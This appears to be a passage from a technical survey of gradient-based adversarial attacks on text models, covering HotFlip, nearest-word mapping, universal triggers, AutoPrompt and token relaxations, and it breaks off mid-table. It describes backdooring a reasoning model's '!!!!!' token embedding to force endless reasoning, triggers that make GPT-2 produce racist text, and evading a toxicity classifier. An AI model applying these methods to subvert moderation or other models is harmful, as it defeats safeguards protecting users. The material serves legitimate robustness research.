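A positive slope means that lowering the coordinate lowers the score of the current label, so a suitable replacement has a smaller value there than the original word. In the toy vocabulary, the gradient of the loss at "good" was (−0.8, 0.6). The score for "positive" falls as the loss rises, so its slopes have the opposite signs, (+, −). Subtracting "dull" from "good" gives (1.6, −0.1), which matches both signs. Subtracting "fine" gives (0.3, 0.5) and subtracting "awful" gives (2.0, 0.3), which both match only the first sign. The algorithm therefore replaces "good" with "dull".

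Signs don't indicate distance, so the algorithm ignores the fact that "dull" is 1.60 away from "good" while "fine" is only 0.58 away. It doesn't check meaning either, and replacing "good" with "dull" changes what the review says.

Papernot and colleagues made the classifier mislabel all 2,000 of its training reviews by changing an average of 9.18 words per review, in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. Before the attack, the classifier labeled every training review correctly but only 78.21% of the test reviews, so it had overfitted heavily. The 100% error rate therefore does not show how well the attack would work on new reviews.

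In an example from Papernot and colleagues, the algorithm changed "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". A reader can still tell that the reviewer disliked the film, but the sentence is no longer grammatical. The researchers left grammar to future work.

### Taking the nearest word

In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) tried the fast gradient sign method on a classifier that reads characters as one-hot vectors. The method changed the label of a motorcycle description from "Means of Transportation" to "Company", but the text became a string such as "aisaaadualepurposecmotorcycle". Changing only the characters with the largest gradients still left obvious errors, including "purboce" for "purpose".

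Gong, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, expected better results from word embeddings because words with similar embeddings often have related meanings. Their method perturbs all the embeddings in a text with an attack designed for images, then replaces each one with the word whose embedding is closest, a step called nearest-word mapping.

In the toy vocabulary, a step of 0.3 from "good" led to (0.76, 0.38). The distances from there to the four words are:

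| Word | Distance after a step of 0.3 | Distance after a step of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| fine | 0.68 | 1.66 |
| dull | 1.36 | 0.89 |
| awful | 1.82 | 1.44 |

After the small step, the nearest word is still "good", so the mapping restores the original text and the attack has no effect. A step of 1.5 in the same direction leads to (1.0, 0.2) + (−1.2, 0.9) = (−0.2, 1.1), which maps to "dull". The mapped word switches from "good" to "dull" at a step length of about 0.96, where the mapped embedding moves the full distance of 1.60 between the two words at once.

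The resulting word's embedding also differs from the point the attacker computed. The embedding of "dull" is 0.89 away from (−0.2, 1.1), and a classifier that is wrong at one of these points may be right at the other.

Gong and colleagues measured the loss by attacking a convolutional network and recording its accuracy before and after mapping the perturbed embeddings back to words. The network used GloVe, a public set of embeddings with 300 numbers for each of about 2.2 million words. The researchers perturbed the embeddings with the sign method, with the raw gradient multiplied by ε, and with DeepFool, an image attack that repeatedly searches for the shortest way across the boundary between two labels. Without an attack, the network's accuracy on IMDB film reviews was 87.9%.

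| Step | ε | Accuracy on perturbed embeddings | Accuracy on the resulting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign method | 0.25 | 12.1% | 67.7% |
| Sign method | 0.30 | 12.1% | 40.7% |
| Sign method | 0.40 | 12.1% | 13.3% |
| Raw gradient | 15 | 68.9% | 85.4% |
| Raw gradient | 100 | 59.3% | 79.6% |
| DeepFool | 20 | 55.7% | 83.0% |
| DeepFool | 50 | 54.5% | 64.2% |

The values of ε are not comparable between methods. For the sign method, ε is the change in each coordinate; for the raw gradient, it is a multiplier; and for DeepFool, it sets how far the attack overshoots the boundary. An overshoot of 1.02 is typical for images, but Gong and colleagues needed 20 to 50 for text because the mapping back to words is what they call "a very strong denoising process".

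The 12.1% in the first three rows equals the share of reviews that the network had misclassified without any attack, probably because the sign method reversed every prediction in embedding space, including the wrong ones. Yet at ε = 0.25, most of the resulting texts still received the correct label. The gap was larger on a set of Reuters news stories with two topics, where the same step reduced accuracy from 98.5% to 1.5% on the embeddings, but accuracy on the resulting text was 96.8%.

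Larger steps remained effective after the embeddings were mapped back to words. At ε = 0.40, the sign method moves an embedding by up to 0.40 × √300, or about 6.9, and the network misclassified the resulting film-review texts almost as often as the perturbed embeddings. The attack can therefore work on real text if the attacker is willing to change enough words.

The sample texts show how much damage this does. DeepFool sometimes fooled the classifier with a single substitution, but the result wasn't always natural, as when "sooooooo cliché" became "sooooooo TahitiNut". One raw-gradient attack changed a reviewer's score from 4/10 to 7/10, which alters the review's actual verdict. The sign method did worst, changing between 9% and 20% of the words in its three published samples and turning part of a news story into "run Switzerland stated to single second extension of two dates".

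Gong and colleagues nevertheless described the texts as being of very high quality. They measured quality with the Word Mover's Distance, the minimum distance that the embedded words of one text must move to match those of the other. This is a weak test of an attack that picks replacements by their closeness in an embedding space. Replacing "cliché" with "TahitiNut" counts as a small change if their vectors are close, and the measure does not account for grammar. Gong and colleagues withdrew *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* two days after posting it, noting that it "lacks some crucial details" and that they would resubmit a full version. Other researchers still used the method as a baseline.

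### Word salad and low success rates

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, say the texts are poor because the method treats all tokens as equally vulnerable and replaces them together, which produces "word-salad outputs". This criticism best fits the sign method, which moves every word that affects the prediction by about the same distance, however much the word matters. With the raw gradient, an unimportant word barely moves and maps back to itself. As a remedy, they describe replacing one word at a time, starting with the most vulnerable, and stopping as soon as the prediction changes. One of their examples is HotFlip, which uses the gradient to choose individual swaps.

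The same group had compared the two approaches in *Elephant in the Room* (2020). Success rates alone can mislead, because an attack that can rewrite the whole text will fool almost any classifier. The group therefore tuned six attacks to similar strength, then scored the resulting texts on fluency and on how much of the original wording they kept. The attacks that relied on nearest-word mapping produced incoherent strings of words.

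*TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) used the two mapped attacks as baselines for its own method. TextBugger ranks the words by their effect on the prediction, then tries five small edits on each, such as inserting a space, swapping two letters or substituting a similar word. Li and colleagues tested three types of classifier on two sets of film reviews. The sign method with nearest-word mapping succeeded on 25.0% to 41.1% of the texts and DeepFool with mapping on 23.9% to 35.2%, compared with 80.2% to 95.2% for TextBugger. Changing 10% of the words at random succeeded on less than 3%, so the gradient still provided useful information after the mapping.

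The results for the convolutional network on IMDB also show how many words each attack changed:

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 1.3% | 10% |
| Sign method and nearest word | 36.2% | 10.6% |
| DeepFool and nearest word | 23.9% | 2.7% |
| TextBugger | 90.5% | 4.2% |

A difference in step size can explain why these success rates seem to conflict with the 13.3% accuracy that Gong and colleagues reached on the same reviews with the same GloVe embeddings. In their experiment, the drop in accuracy corresponds to a success rate of roughly 23% at ε = 0.25 and 54% at ε = 0.30, and the 36.2% lies between the two. The comparison also favours TextBugger because it can misspell words. A misspelling such as "awfuly" is missing from the classifier's dictionary, so the classifier treats it as an unknown word and loses the information the original word carried. Nearest-word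 mapping can't have this effect because it only produces words from the dictionary.

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization* (2018) similarly concluded that attacks using gradients at the embedding layer are efficient but "suffer from poor success rate".

Even a perfect mapping back to words would not guarantee that a text keeps its meaning. Li and colleagues found that in word2vec, another widely used set of embeddings, "better" could be the nearest neighbour of "worst". An attack that makes this swap in a review reverses the opinion it expresses.

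### Perturbations that point at real words

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) trained with perturbed embeddings and also wanted to know what the perturbations meant. In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, they tried to read the perturbations of Miyato and colleagues as word substitutions by finding the word each one pointed towards most closely. The resulting substitutions made little sense. In a sentence with a grammatical error, for example, the perturbation of "practise" pointed most closely towards the misspelt word "UNFORTUNETELY". Sato and colleagues concluded that these perturbations hardly point at any word.

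They therefore built each perturbation out of directions that do lead to words. For a word with embedding x and a neighbour with embedding wₖ, the direction is the vector between them, scaled to length 1:

dₖ = (wₖ − x) / ‖wₖ − x‖.

The perturbation is a weighted sum of these directions:

r = Σ αₖ dₖ.

The gradient now determines the weights instead of the perturbation itself:

α = ε · g / ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.

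A sum over the whole vocabulary would be too expensive, so Sato and colleagues used only the ten nearest neighbours of each word.

In the toy vocabulary, the gradient at "good" with respect to each word's weight is −0.10 for "fine", 0.84 for "dull" and 0.70 for "awful". With ε = 0.3, the weights become −0.03, 0.23 and 0.19. "Dull" has the largest weight, so the perturbation can be read as a step toward replacing "good" with "dull". The perturbed embedding is about (0.60, 0.21), which doesn't correspond to any word, and the nearest word is still "good". The method makes the perturbation's direction readable, but the classifier still trains on points between words.

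Sato and colleagues expected the restriction to reduce accuracy, but in most of their tests it didn't. On IMDB, the error rate was 7.05% without adversarial training, 6.12% with unrestricted perturbations and 6.08% with restricted ones. On Rotten Tomatoes, the restriction lowered the error rate from 15.84% to 14.24%. On DBpedia, it raised the error rate from 0.92% to 0.99%, slightly above the 0.94% of ordinary training. Pushing towards randomly chosen neighbouring words gave 6.69% on IMDB, so the choice of neighbour matters.

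The perturbations were also easier to interpret. In a positive review, the method pushed "better" towards "worse". Where "practise" was used wrongly, it pushed the word towards the correct one, "play".

Sato and colleagues produced real adversarial texts by taking the word with the largest perturbation and replacing it with the word the perturbation pointed to. In one negative review, changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" made the classifier call the review positive. The change preserves the meaning and grammar, so this is a genuine adversarial example. They published a few such cases but no success rate, so it is unclear how often the replacement works. Wang and colleagues judged texts made this way more readable than those from plain nearest-word mapping.

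Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, objected that the weights could be negative, as the one for "fine" is in the toy example, and that a perturbation could therefore push a word away from its neighbours as well as towards them. A mixture of ten or more directions is also hard to read as a single substitution. Their own method, sparse projected gradient descent, starts from the ordinary perturbation and makes two changes:

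- It keeps only the largest perturbations in a text and sets the others to zero. In the main experiment, 75% of the words stayed exactly where they were.
- It replaces each remaining perturbation with its projection onto the best-aligned direction to one of the 15 nearest neighbours.

In the toy vocabulary, the ordinary perturbation of "good" is (−0.24, 0.18), and the direction best aligned with it is the one from "good" to "dull". Projecting the perturbation onto that direction gives (−0.25, 0.02), which moves "good" about a sixth of the way to "dull" and towards no other word.

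Barham and Feizi judged the perturbed texts by perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Lower values mean more natural text. The original reviews had a perplexity of 117.93.

| Training | Rise in perplexity | Test accuracy on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbations | – | 92.69% |
| Unrestricted perturbations | 4.60 | 93.58% |
| Sato and colleagues | 5.93 | 93.58% |
| Barham and Feizi | 1.09 | 93.54% |

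The restricted method of Sato and colleagues produced less natural sequences than unrestricted perturbations did. Barham and Feizi suspect this is because the method doesn't limit how many neighbour directions it mixes into a perturbation and because it needs a larger ε, 15 instead of 5. Their own perturbations were much closer to natural text and reduced accuracy very little. They concluded that more realistic adversarial examples regularise better, but the table does not support this, since the most realistic perturbations gave marginally lower accuracy.

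Barham and Feizi also mention that, at the best settings for all three methods, the perturbed vectors usually still lie closest to the original word, so mapping each vector to its nearest word would give back the original review. The substitute words that both teams display indicate the direction of a perturbation, and a classifier that errs on the perturbed embedding may well classify the review correctly when it contains the substitute word itself.

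### The same failure in a reasoning model

The problem has persisted in much larger models. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They optimised a single embedding, placed in front of the user's question, to make the model continue with words such as "Wait" or "But" whenever it finished a step. On 50 school mathematics problems, R1-Llama, which has 8 billion parameters, reached the 4,000-token limit in 2% of cases without the optimised embedding and in all cases with it.

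Replacing the optimised embedding with that of the nearest real token made the attack fail. The attack loss, which measures how far the model is from the behaviour the attacker wants, returned to about its level before the optimisation. The researchers' explanation is that the nearest token's embedding is too far from the optimised one for the attack to work.

Several repairs failed. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the embedding during the optimisation to make it tolerate larger errors. The attack still converged with noise of standard deviation 0.2, compared with about 0.02 for the values in the model's own embeddings, but it failed again after the mapping. This suggests that the optimised embedding lay far outside the region of real tokens, or that the shift to a real token does harm that random noise of a similar size does not. Mapping to the nearest token every 300 steps during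 the optimisation did not help either. The loss jumped at each mapping, and the jumps did not shrink. Other measures of distance, including cosine similarity, gave no better result.

In the end they changed the model instead of the text, overwriting the stored embedding of a rarely used token, "!!!!!", with the optimised one. Anyone who typed this token would then set off the endless reasoning. The attack succeeded in every test on four reasoning models, but it requires the attacker to alter the model before the victim installs it.

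## How can a gradient choose which token to swap?

A single gradient calculation estimates how much each possible swap of one token for another would raise the loss. An attacker who makes the swap with the highest estimate never has to turn a perturbed embedding back into words, because the input always consists of real tokens. But the estimate is often wrong, because a gradient is reliable only for small steps and a swap moves an embedding much further. Several later methods therefore used the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then ran the model on each candidate.

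### A flip as a vector

HotFlip (Ebrahimi et al.) represents a token swap, or flip, as a change to the token's one-hot vector. Replacing token a with token b means adding a vector with −1 at position a, +1 at position b and 0 everywhere else.

The gradient of the loss with respect to a one-hot vector contains one slope for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that don't appear in the text. The slope at token b, s(b), shows how fast the loss would rise if the attacker blended in a little of that token. The dot product of the slopes with the flip vector leaves only two terms:

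change in loss ≈ s(b) − s(a).

The attacker computes this difference for every position in the text and every token in the vocabulary, then makes the swap with the largest one. One forward and one backward pass through the model give all the slopes. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, computing the exact changes would require a forward pass for every possible swap.

### The same gradient as for embeddings

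A token's embedding is x = Vz, the embedding matrix times the one-hot vector. By the chain rule, the slope at token b is the dot product of its embedding v(b) with g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the current embedding:

s(b) = v(b) · g.

HotFlip's estimate is therefore

s(b) − s(a) = (v(b) − v(a)) · g.

The two forms are exactly equal because the embedding is a linear function of the one-hot vector. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains that the matrix matters in practice because a program can take a gradient through the multiplication but not through the equivalent table lookup. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) starts from the embeddings instead and arrives at the second form.

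Miyato and colleagues used the same g to compute their embedding perturbations. Both methods maximize δ · g over the changes δ they allow. An embedding perturbation can point in any direction but can be no longer than ε. HotFlip sets no limit on length, but each change must be a difference v(b) − v(a), which ends exactly at a real token.

In the toy vocabulary, with g = (−0.8, 0.6) at "good", the numbers are:

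| Token | Slope | Estimated change in loss | Distance from "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | −0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| fine | −0.74 | −0.06 | 0.58 |
| dull | 0.66 | 1.34 | 1.60 |
| awful | 0.74 | 1.42 | 2.02 |

HotFlip replaces "good" with "awful". Nearest-word mapping returned "good" after a step of 0.3 and "dull" after a step of 1.5, and it would return "awful" only after a step of more than 9.5. The mapping tends to select words close to the point the attacker computed, whereas HotFlip's linear estimate ignores distance and tends to select words far along the gradient. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) tried both in the same search and found that the linear estimate converged faster than a gradient step followed by nearest-word mapping.

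The swap from "good" to "awful" also reverses the meaning of the review. The formula doesn't account for meaning, so an attacker has to add a separate constraint to preserve it. Suppose the attacker accepts only words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original, meaning the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Only "fine" qualifies, at 0.82, but its estimate is negative, so the attacker has no useful swap left.

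### Searching for several flips

One flip is often not enough to change a label. A greedy search makes the best flip, recomputes the gradient on the new text and repeats, but it can commit early to a flip that combines badly with later ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues use beam search, which keeps the b most promising texts at every step:

1. Run the model forward and backward on each text in the beam to obtain its slopes.
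2. Estimate the effect of every possible flip in each text.
3. Add each estimate to the total for the flips already made, and keep the b texts with the highest totals.
4. Repeat until the classifier errs or the text contains r flips.

This takes on the order of b × r forward passes and the same number of backward passes. Computing the exact loss for every candidate would take on the order of b × r × L × |V| passes, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, a beam of 10 and a limit of 20 flips, that is 2.8 million passes, compared with 200 forward and 200 backward passes using the gradient.

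The same calculation works for insertions and deletions. Inserting a character shifts the rest of the word to the right, and deleting one shifts it to the left, so either edit amounts to a flip at each of the following positions. These edits have longer vectors than a single flip, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide each vector by √(2N), where N is the number of flips, to make the estimates comparable.

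Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, measured how much the search matters by attacking a classifier of toxic online comments and counting the character flips needed to change its label. The third column excludes the 15% of comments that consist mostly of repeated profanities, which take many flips to disguise.

| Search | Flips, all comments | Flips, 85% of comments | Time per attack |
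|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 56.0 | 24.57 | – |
| HotFlip, beam of 1 | 13.8 | 2.24 | 1.0 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 1.2 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.3 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 | 6.5 |

The greedy search did almost as well as beam search on most comments and much worse only on the hard ones. HotFlip+, Gil and colleagues' own variant, discards flips with poor estimates and runs the classifier on many of the rest, because the gradient's estimate is "not guaranteed to be correct". It needed the fewest flips but took more than six times as long as the greedy search.

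### How far off the estimate can be

The toy example shows how the estimate goes wrong. In the earlier run of projected gradient descent, a step of only 0.2 changed the gradient from (−0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8). With the second gradient, the estimates for replacing "good" would be 1.04 with "dull" and 0.96 with "awful", which reverses their order. The swap from "good" to "awful" covers a distance of 2.02, about ten times that step, and the slope can change many times along the way.

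In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018), the gradient estimate predicted fairly well which sentences' loss would rise most, but poorly by how much. The researchers flipped one character in every word of German test sentences, always choosing the flip with the highest estimate, and compared the predicted rise in loss with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 is a perfect ordering, and the predictions varied less than the true values. Part of the error may come from making all the flips at once, since the prediction adds up their separate effects. For attacks with several flips, the researchers got better results by ranking the texts in the beam by their true loss so far plus the estimate for the next flip, whereas HotFlip's original ranking added up estimates alone.

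Picking the single best token is harder. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) used the estimate to write passages that a search system would return for many unrelated queries. The token with the best estimate was the best replacement only 9% of the time, but the best replacement was among the top ten 58% of the time. These results support using the gradient to shortlist tokens rather than to choose one.

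Cardoso and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. They searched for prompts that strongly activate a chosen direction in the model's internal representations. Among the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates, helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranks, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks. The estimate also undervalued some tokens that would have helped, mostly punctuation and formatting.

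One remedy is to allow only short moves. Michel and colleagues restricted each replacement to the ten nearest neighbours of the original word, partly because the linear estimate is more likely to hold for short moves. Another remedy is to check candidates by running the model, as HotFlip+ does.

Neither remedy helps much if the gradient itself is misleading. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes a sentiment classifier altered so that its gradients drew attention away from the words that determined its predictions. In one version, HotFlip's first flips were wasted on stop words (common words such as "the"). In another, which directed the gradient to the first word, 31.4% of texts needed two flips. With the original classifier, one flip had been enough for 31.7% of texts. A model can therefore resist HotFlip without being any less vulnerable to attacks that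 don't rely on its gradients.

### Attacks on characters

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip mainly for classifiers that read text character by character. They tested it on a tenth of the 7,600 test stories in AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories. The attack used beam search with a width of 10 and could change up to 10% of the characters. Each change had to produce a string outside the vocabulary, which made the attack less likely to turn one meaningful word into another.

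HotFlip made the classifier choose a wrong category with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the stories. The attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters to fool the classifier at a confidence threshold of 50%. Greedy search was less effective, especially at producing confident errors. About 80% of the edits were flips, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

Changing one character was sometimes enough to change the predicted category. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about the South African township of Soweto changed the prediction from World, with 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, with 95%. The low initial confidence made the original prediction easy to change. In a second example, changing "opposition" to "oBposition" changed the prediction for a story on British politics from World to Business.

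The edits had little effect on human readers. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to categorise 600 stories that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. HotFlip had altered half of the stories, and the classifier mislabelled every altered one. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean stories and 85.71% on the altered ones.

A character-level model is vulnerable to such edits because it builds its representation of a word from its letters. Changing "local" to "loral" moved the word's internal representation close to "moral" and "coral", and changing "talk" to "taln" moved it close to "tall" and "tale". A model that reads whole words would treat "loral" as an unknown word instead of mistaking it for another.

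HotFlip needs the model's gradients, but a network trained to imitate it can attack models whose gradients are unavailable. Gil and colleagues trained such a network on the flips that HotFlip made against their own toxicity classifier. They used it to alter 136 toxic comments, then submitted the results to Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. The service no longer rated 42% of them as toxic. Human annotators rated 87.6% of comments altered by a similar version of the network as toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered toxic comments.

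### Attacks on words

The formula works equally well for whole words, but preserving the meaning becomes much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a convolutional network that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They allowed a swap only under these conditions:

- The embeddings of the two words have a cosine similarity above 0.8.
- Both words are the same part of speech.
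- The original word is not a stop word.
- The new word is not just another form of the old one, such as a plural.

With these restrictions, one or two flips produced only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences the classifier had labelled correctly. In one negative review, "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable", replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the classifier's answer, although the sentence still condemns the film. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples are too rare to pose much of a threat.

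The 2% figure depends on strict conditions, so it doesn't show that word-level classifiers are robust in general. A looser definition of similarity would allow more swaps, but also more changes of meaning. *OutFlip* (2021) included the similarity and part-of-speech conditions in the maximisation itself and used the altered sentences as examples of requests that a classifier should recognise as outside its domain.

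Michel and colleagues measured this trade-off in machine translation. They argued that an attack should count only if it preserves the meaning of the source sentence and destroys the meaning of the translation. They measured similarity with chrF, which compares short runs of characters. Of the three measures they tried, it agreed best with human ratings. The table shows results for an LSTM that translates French into English word by word.

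| Allowed replacements | Loss of translation quality | Similarity to the original French |
|---|---|---|
| Any word | 25.6% | 74.3 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 15.2% | 77.6 |
| Misspellings with swapped letters | 23.6% | 86.6 |

Without restrictions, the attack replaced "Pourquoi" ("why") with "construisant" ("building"), so we learn nothing about the model from a bad translation of the result. Restricting swaps to nearest neighbours in embedding space still allowed "interrogez" ("interrogate"), which is hardly better, so this restriction did little to guarantee that the meaning was preserved. The misspelling "Puorquoi" left the question readable. Misspellings did almost as much damage as unrestricted swaps and stayed closest to the original, although their chrF scores are somewhat inflated because they keep most of the letters.

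### One phrase for many inputs

Wallace and colleagues avoided the problem of editing a text by leaving it intact and adding a short phrase in front. They also wanted the same phrase to work on every input. A universal adversarial trigger t is the phrase with the lowest average loss for the attacker's chosen answer ỹ over all texts x in a dataset:

t = argmin E[L(ỹ, f(t; x))],

where f(t; x) is the model's output for the text with the phrase attached. The attacker needs the model's gradients only to find the phrase, and afterwards anyone can use it. The search runs as follows:

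1. Start with a filler phrase such as "the the the" and attach it to every text in a batch.
2. Average the gradient at each position of the phrase over the batch.
3. For each position, list the tokens whose estimated effect, (v(b) − v(a)) · g, lowers the loss most.
4. Run the model with these candidates, typically 20 to 100 per position, and keep the phrases with the lowest true loss.
5. Repeat on further batches.

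The estimate is the same as HotFlip's, but with an averaged gradient and the opposite sign. The sign changes because the attacker now lowers the loss for a wrong answer instead of raising the loss for the right one. Checking more candidates with the true loss improved the results greatly. A wider beam helped little with classifiers but considerably with question answering.

In sentiment analysis, Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express a sentiment, so that the attack could not simply add "amazing" to a negative review. Adding the phrase "zoning tapping fiennes" to positive reviews lowered an LSTM's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Adding a single word lowered it to 46%, and adding ten words lowered it to 13%.

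In the SNLI dataset, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence reduced one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.15% on pairs where that sentence had followed from the first. Another model, which the researchers had not used to find the word, fell from 90.9% to 0.5%. A reader might also see a contradiction in a sentence that begins with "nobody", but "championship" creates no such contradiction and still reduced the first model's accuracy to 0.06%. Pairs that already contradicted each other were much harder to attack, and accuracy on them fell by an average of 8 to 19 points.

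The SNLI triggers work largely because of a flaw in the data. "Nobody" is the word most strongly associated with contradictions in the training set, so the models had learned to rely on it. Wallace and colleagues also found similar triggers without a gradient by choosing words that often accompany a label. "No" cut accuracy to 2.26% and "tv" cut it to 1.45%. The gradient search is therefore useful here mainly for discovering what the models had learned.

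Question answering offers better evidence for the search itself. In the SQuAD dataset, a model answers each question by selecting words from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues placed a false answer in front of each paragraph and optimised the words around it. They counted an attack as successful only if the model selected exactly the false answer.

| Question type | False answer | Success with the answer alone | Success with the trigger |
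|---|---|---|---|
| Why | "to kill american people" | 0.6% | 31.6% |
| Who | "donald trump" | 13.8% | 48.3% |
| When | "january 2014" | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| Where | "new york" | 16.9% | 46.7% |

These figures are for BiDAF, the model whose gradients guided the search. The 72% success rate for "why" questions in the paper's abstract comes from a different model and a shortened trigger, "why how because" followed by the false answer. The same trigger words often worked with other false answers, and when the researchers cut each question down to its question word, the success rate was between 96% and 100%. BiDAF evidently chose answers that looked like the right type and made little use of the rest of the question. Common word associations explained the triggers on SNLI but not these. Phrases that Wallace and colleagues built from words typical of each question type did only slightly better than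 the false answer alone.

They also attacked GPT-2, a language model that writes text instead of choosing a label. The search maximised the probability of about thirty hand-written racist statements and produced a nonsensical string of six tokens. The researchers judged 63 of 100 continuations by the smallest GPT-2 to be explicitly racist, compared with 58 for a larger GPT-2 that they had not used in the search. One of the six tokens names an ethnic group, but on its own it led to explicitly racist text in only 2% of samples. The researchers acknowledge that the labels are subjective, but the gap between 2% and 63% is too large for subjectivity to explain.

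### From attack to prompt: shortlists and AutoPrompt

An earlier attack on text-generating models also combined the gradient with exact checks. He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, looked for inputs that would make a dialogue model insult or threaten its user. They first optimised freely adjustable vectors in place of one-hot vectors. With these vectors as input, a technical-support model produced 63.4% of the ordinary replies on a list, but it produced none of them after He and Glass converted the vectors back into words.

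They therefore worked with real words from then on. At each position, they used the gradient to select 100 candidates from a vocabulary of 10,000, then chose among them by computing the model's true loss. For 57.7% of a list of malicious replies, they found an input that made the words of the reply at least as probable, on average, as those of a typical response. Even with such an input, the model would not necessarily give the reply often, and it very rarely did when it chose the most probable word at each step.

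In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the method constructively, to find out what BERT and RoBERTa had learned in pretraining without changing their weights. Since these models fill in missing words, a researcher can attach a few words and a blank to a film review and see whether the model fills the blank with a positive or a negative word. The result depends heavily on the wording of this prompt, so Shin and colleagues used a gradient search to write it.

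AutoPrompt adds the same few trigger tokens to every input and replaces them one at a time. The score of a candidate token w is

v(w) · g,

where g is now the gradient of the log-probability of the correct answer. Subtracting the embedding of the current token would lower all the scores equally, so it would not change the ranking. The 10 to 100 tokens with the highest scores form the shortlist. The program then runs the model with each of them on a separate batch of examples and keeps the best. Finally, it returns whichever prompt did best on held-out data, which guards against a prompt that suits only the examples used in the search. Greedy coordinate gradient, a later attack on safety-trained language models, relies on the same combination of a gradient shortlist and exact checks.

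The automatic prompts worked much better than hand-written ones. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, RoBERTa's accuracy was 85.2% with a hand-written prompt and 91.4% with the best automatic one, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". Fine-tuning reached 96.7%, but it changes the model. On LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, BERT's first guess was right 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier method that used a single prompt for each type of fact.

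Shin and colleagues regard such scores as a lower bound on the knowledge in a model, because a better prompt might bring out more. But the search uses labelled examples, so a prompt can carry information about the answers. To limit this, the researchers kept proper nouns and the correct answers from the training data out of the LAMA prompts. They also found that with unbalanced data, a prompt often just made the most common label more likely. The search could be brittle, and neither automatic nor manual prompts did much better than chance on two harder tasks, judging whether two sentences are paraphrases and whether one follows from the other.

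## How can an attack optimise a distribution over tokens?

An attack can assign each position in a text a probability for every token in the vocabulary and feed the model the resulting weighted average of embeddings. It adjusts the probabilities using gradients, then samples real tokens from them. This lets the attacker change all positions at once instead of choosing one swap at a time. The attack can fail if the model misclassifies the averaged embeddings but correctly classifies the sampled texts.

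### Averaging embeddings

A relaxation replaces a discrete choice with a continuous quantity that a gradient can adjust. For tokens, the discrete choice is a one-hot vector, and the relaxed version is a probability vector π, whose entries are at least 0 and add up to 1. The embedding matrix works on both in the same way:

e(π) = Σⱼ πⱼ e(j),

where e(j) is the embedding of token j. In the toy vocabulary, a mixture of 70% "good" and 30% "awful" gives

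0.7 × (1.0, 0.2) + 0.3 × (−1.0, −0.1) = (0.4, 0.11).

No word has this embedding either, but the attacker can turn it back into words using the probabilities used to compute it, drawing "good" seven times out of ten and "awful" three times out of ten.

An ordinary gradient step could make a probability negative or change the total. The attacker therefore stores an unrestricted number θⱼ for each token and converts these numbers to probabilities with the softmax function:

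πⱼ = exp(θⱼ) / Σᵥ exp(θᵥ).

### Passing a gradient through a random draw

The attacker wants texts drawn from the distribution to fool the model, not just the averaged embeddings. Gradients cannot pass through a random draw, because a slight change in the probabilities usually leaves the drawn token unchanged and occasionally switches it to a completely different one.

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, found a way round this. They started from an older method of sampling, the Gumbel-max trick. For each token, a program draws a random number u between 0 and 1, computes the noise g = −log(−log u), and adds it to θ. The token with the highest total wins, and each token wins with exactly its softmax probability. Jang and colleagues then replaced the choice of the highest total with another softmax:

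π̃ⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ)/T).

The noise doesn't depend on θ, so for a fixed noise sample, π̃ is differentiable with respect to θ. The temperature T controls how close π̃ is to a one-hot vector.

Suppose "good" has a probability of 0.7 and "awful" 0.3, so their θ values are log 0.7 = −0.36 and log 0.3 = −1.20. If the noise is 0.2 for "good" and 0.8 for "awful", the totals are −0.16 and −0.40, and "good" wins. The softmax gives these mixtures:

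| Temperature | Weight of "good" | Weight of "awful" | Embedding |
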